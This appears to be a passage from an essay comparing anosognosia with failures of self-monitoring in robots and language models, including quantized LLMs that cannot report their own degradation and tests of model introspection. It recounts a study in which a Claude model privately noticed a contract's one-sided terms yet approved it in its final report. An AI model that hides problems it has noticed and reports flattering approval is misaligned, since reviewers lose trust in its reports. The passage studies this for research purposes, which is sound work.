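A faulty sensor can also produce a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a robot's straight arm reaches 50 cm, but someone has knocked the camera that measures it, so the camera reads 46 cm. A working camera would give the same reading for a bent arm that reached only 46 cm. If the robot assumes its camera is correct, it will infer that its arm is bent and reach 4 cm too far when it aims for a programmed position. More data from the same camera won't reveal the mistake.

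Christopher Thierauf and colleagues dealt with this kind of ambiguity in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (2024). Their robot arm had to assemble a box with a person's help, and the researchers simulated faults in its parts. When something went wrong, the robot told the person what it had detected and made test movements to find out whether the arm or the camera was responsible. The reasoning behind such tests looks like this:

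| Test | If the camera is faulty | If the arm is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The camera watches the arm move | Abnormal | Abnormal |
| Sensors in the joints measure the arm's movement | Normal | Abnormal |
| The camera looks at an object in a known position | Abnormal | Normal |

Watching the arm can show that something is wrong, but not which part is faulty. The other two tests distinguish between the possible faults because each test leaves out one of the parts in question. They work only if the joint sensors are working properly, somebody knows where the object is, and the program that interprets the results is undamaged.

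### How far the comparison with anosognosia goes

The comparison holds best for the structure of the problem. A monitor can be physically separate from the system it checks and still lose its input at the same moment, as a brain area can when a stroke cuts the fibres that supply it. In robots, the monitor and the system it checks often share a camera or training data. The measured overlap between the misses of Liu and colleagues' detector and predictor is an example. It is easier to interpret than most lesion maps because the engineers know exactly what the two parts share.

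VLAs also resemble people with blindsight in that their output can omit information that is present inside them. The output probabilities that Gu and colleagues tested predicted failure poorly, while a small network that read the activations did much better. But D.B. used the hidden information himself when he pointed at a light, and nobody has shown that VLAs use theirs. In these studies, a separate program read it. D.B.'s condition also resulted from injury, whereas the activations resulted from training.

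The cause of failure usually differs too. Strokes destroy tissue, but most of the robots in these studies had no broken parts and failed on images or tasks that their training had not prepared them for. Their mistakes are more like that of a healthy person who walks into a clean glass door because the evidence is misleading, even though their eyes and brain are working normally. The robot's problem is also easier to reverse. Removing the black rectangle from the camera image restores OpenVLA's usual performance, and engineers can add the failures they collect to the monitor's training data.

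Patients can admit a failure and still believe they have no deficit, as in Kirsch's study. Most robot monitors hold no such belief. They calculate a score from current or recent data, and a score below the threshold means only that no alarm sounds. Weinstein and Kahn's theory of denial as self-protection doesn't apply to robots, which have no self-image to preserve and gain nothing by overlooking a fault. Robots can miss their own failures without any motive, which weakens the inference from missed failures to motivated denial but doesn't show that patients have no motives.

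Anosodiaphoria has only a superficial parallel in robots. In Liu and colleagues' tests on real robots, the monitor recorded its alarms while the robot carried on as before, whereas Daftry and colleagues connected the alarm to an emergency manoeuvre. The difference was a design choice. People with anosodiaphoria lack concern about their deficit, but a robot can respond properly to an alarm without concern.

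Robots allow an experiment that doctors can't do. A researcher can block the camera, corrupt the monitor's network, or do both, and count the missed failures in each case. This would measure how much more often a monitor misses a fault when the fault also affects the monitor.

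## Language models asked about their own degradation

Most robot monitors only output a score, but a language model can answer questions about itself. Researchers can therefore degrade a model by a known amount and ask it whether anything is wrong, as a doctor asks a stroke patient about a paralysed arm. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) did this in *Anosognosia in LLMs* with four openly available models of 8 billion to 32 billion weights.

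Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and uses to calculate every answer. Quantization rounds them so that they take up less memory. Suppose the weights in one group range from −0.40 to 0.35 and originally take up 16 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, which would be 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.12 would become 0.10. Eight bits can represent 256 values, and the same weight would become about 0.1206.

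Izawa and colleagues made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model with three rounding methods, GPTQ, AWQ and simple rounding to the nearest value. They asked every version, including the 16-bit originals, whether its internals had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. Each question came in 240 variants, and the models had to choose an option without reasoning first.

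The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but two other models hardly changed, and the answers varied by nearly 20 percentage points between rounding methods. Video replay has helped some patients, so the researchers tried something similar, showing each version one of its own answers to a general question before asking again. This did not consistently improve the results.

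### A signal that the answers did not reflect

The models might have failed because quantization left no trace they could detect, or because it left one they didn't use. Izawa and colleagues tested which with linear probes, like those that predict failures from a robot policy's activations. Each probe sorted examples by precision (16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit), so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

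| What the probe read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text generated by the three versions | Just below 40% |
| Activations before the first quantized layer | 33% |
| Activations just after the first quantized layer | Nearly 100% |
| Activations in the last third of the layers | Lower, but above 80% |

In the first row, the 16-bit model read the text and the probe used its activations. In the other rows, all three versions received the same prompts, so the probe could rely only on differences in their calculations.

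The probe could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit versions, although most 8-bit versions did as well on tests as the originals. It was detecting how the weights had changed, whether or not the change had made the model worse, so its high accuracy doesn't mean that the activations contained a sign of impairment.

The researchers next trained one LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions each report their own precision. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100%. When they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies labelled as if they were different, accuracy stayed at chance, so the adapter must have used internal differences between the versions.

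But the training, which used only GPTQ, did not carry over to other rounding methods. With AWQ or simple rounding, the 8-bit versions always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell greatly when GPTQ rounded weights in groups of a different size, and training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not fix the problem. The trained 16-bit versions also became more likely to say they were modified or quantized. The adapter had matched particular patterns to labels, much as patients can learn the expected answers in repeated interviews.

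### How the models compare with patients

| | Patients | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A stroke may destroy it or cut it off | Present from the first quantized layer |
| **Standard for comparison** | Memories of normal ability, often out of date | No evidence of a stored standard for 16-bit operation |
| **Watching their own performance** | Restored awareness in some cases | No consistent improvement |
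| **Earlier ability to detect the fault** | Usually present before the damage | Probably never developed |

The signal survives but doesn't affect the answers, so the models resemble people with blindsight more than stroke patients whose monitor is destroyed. The resemblance is limited because the models didn't use the signal even though they had to choose an option. As with the robot policies, only a separate program used it. A strict criterion probably doesn't explain why the signal didn't affect the answers, because it would still have let the signal shift them slightly, and the 8-bit versions' answers showed no meaningful shift.

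The comparison with video replay is weaker. L.M.'s film showed an arm that plainly wasn't moving, and she knew what a moving arm looked like. The models' text contained so little trace of quantization that even a probe could barely classify it. Showing a model one of its own answers is more like showing L.M. a film in which she sits still and nobody asks her to move, which would reveal little about her paralysis.

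Having answers to compare did help. Izawa and colleagues trained the 16-bit models to recognise the precision of the model that wrote a text. When the models saw a single answer, their accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38%. With answers from all three versions, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but still confused the other two. However, the undamaged models were judging the text, so the test shows what an outside observer could learn.

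An outside observer with more evidence can do much better. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) replaced a block of weights in a copy of a 27-billion-weight model with random numbers, which left the copy almost unable to solve problems. The undamaged model, rather than the damaged copy, made the diagnosis. It used tests and direct access to the copy's weights to find the fault, then restored the copy to over 80% of the original's accuracy on image tasks.

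### Was there a deficit to notice?

Patients with anosognosia have lost an obvious ability, while quantization may cost a model very little. Izawa and colleagues measured the loss with two tests, one of which, MMLU-Pro, is a difficult exam covering many academic subjects:

| Model | 16-bit score | Average change at 8 bits | Average change at 4 bits | Largest loss in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
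| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −6.4 | −11.0 | −25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −15.7 | −43.3 |

For three of the four models, the 8-bit versions had essentially no deficit to report. This objection is weaker for the worst 4-bit versions. Simple rounding reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 69.1 to 25.8, yet the model's reports at 4 bits hardly changed when averaged over rounding methods. That average could hide a change in the most damaged version, so a better test would compare each version's reports with its loss in score.

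The models also had no training in reporting their precision. Izawa and colleagues acknowledge that human anosognosia results from damage to working self-monitoring circuits, whereas the models probably never developed such circuits. Their failure is more like the natural blind spot than a loss caused by a stroke.

The most serious objection to these questions is that a model could be wrong about its bit-width and right about what it can do, just as a patient who doesn't know which artery is blocked can still know that an arm is paralysed. To test for something like anosognosia, researchers could ask each version to predict its exam score, as studies of Alzheimer's disease ask patients to predict their scores on memory tests. If the damaged Qwen3-32B predicted 69 and scored 26, it would be overestimating its ability, as patients with anosognosia do.

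### Seeing a flaw and approving the document

Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist, has applied the term anosodiaphoria to language models. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions in four long documents, including a contract and a technical specification. In the contract, for example, one section sent all disputes to arbitration and another gave a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Fukui gave each document either to one copy of a model or to five copies that each reviewed different sections, whose work was combined into a single report.

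Nine of the ten model configurations missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions when one copy read everything. When five copies shared the work, they missed between 74% and 100%. This resembles a disconnection, because every copy worked but the two conflicting facts rarely came together. Fukui later found that the instructions assigning the sections had not matched the documents. With corrected instructions, one model's detection rate still fell from 87.5% to 15%.

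The comparison with anosodiaphoria is based on what some copies wrote in private notes during the task. In one run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a copy noted that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", and listed the sections responsible. The final report mentioned none of the four contradictions and approved the work. Fukui argues that the model perceived the problem but did not treat it as important, and calls this a behavioural analogue of anosodiaphoria, not a diagnosis.

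A contract that always favours one side may be unfair without contradicting itself, so the note isn't proof that the copy had found the planted contradictions. The notes also came from individual copies, while the report combined the work of several, so the information may have been lost between the notes and the report. And the flaw was in a contract, not in the model.

Nobody knows how often this happens. Fukui tried using another language model to count such reports, but only 17% to 50% of the cases it flagged were correct, depending on its instructions. Searching for reassuring phrases did not work either. A general reluctance to raise alarms doesn't fully explain the example. This version of Opus 4.7 tended towards silence, but it was the least reluctant of the six configurations whose criterion Fukui could interpret, with the lowest criterion (c = 0.96).

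### When models do report their internal states

Other experiments have found that models can sometimes report a change inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, produced such changes deliberately:

1. He recorded a model's activations when the prompt was about a particular word, such as "dust".
2. He subtracted its average activations for other words, leaving a pattern that represented "dust".
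3. He added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A success counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from reading the word in its own output.

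After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The word affected its answer although it denied the injection, much as implicit awareness affects a patient's behaviour. With very strong injections, the model talked about the word without reporting anything odd, or produced garbled text. These stronger disturbances should have been easier to detect, but they also disabled the report, which makes this a common-cause failure. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

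Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested self-knowledge in *Looking Inward* by training models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of an answer they would give. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so its self-assessment had partly updated, unlike the petrified self in Alzheimer's disease. But the models couldn't predict features of longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

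Critics question whether such results require access to internal states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that one model may predict itself better than another does simply because the two models differ. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that programs with access only to the input text did equally well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that correctly report their sampling temperature, which controls how random their text is, because another model can infer the temperature from the same text. Quantization is a stricter test because a model's text reveals so little about its precision. If a model reliably reported its precision across unfamiliar rounding methods, that would be hard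 to explain without access to its internal state.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts, 2026) provides the best contrast with Izawa's results. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed eight models' activations during one sentence, either by randomly removing some of them or by adding random numbers. All eight models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, though most struggled to name the kind of disturbance. These models are about the same size as Izawa's, so size doesn't explain the difference. They could compare the disturbed sentence with undisturbed ones, whereas quantization affects every sentence equally, so a quantized model has no normal sentence for comparison. Izawa and colleagues suggest training a model to memorise what its activations look like at full precision and report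 any departure from that, which would give its comparator a standard to use.
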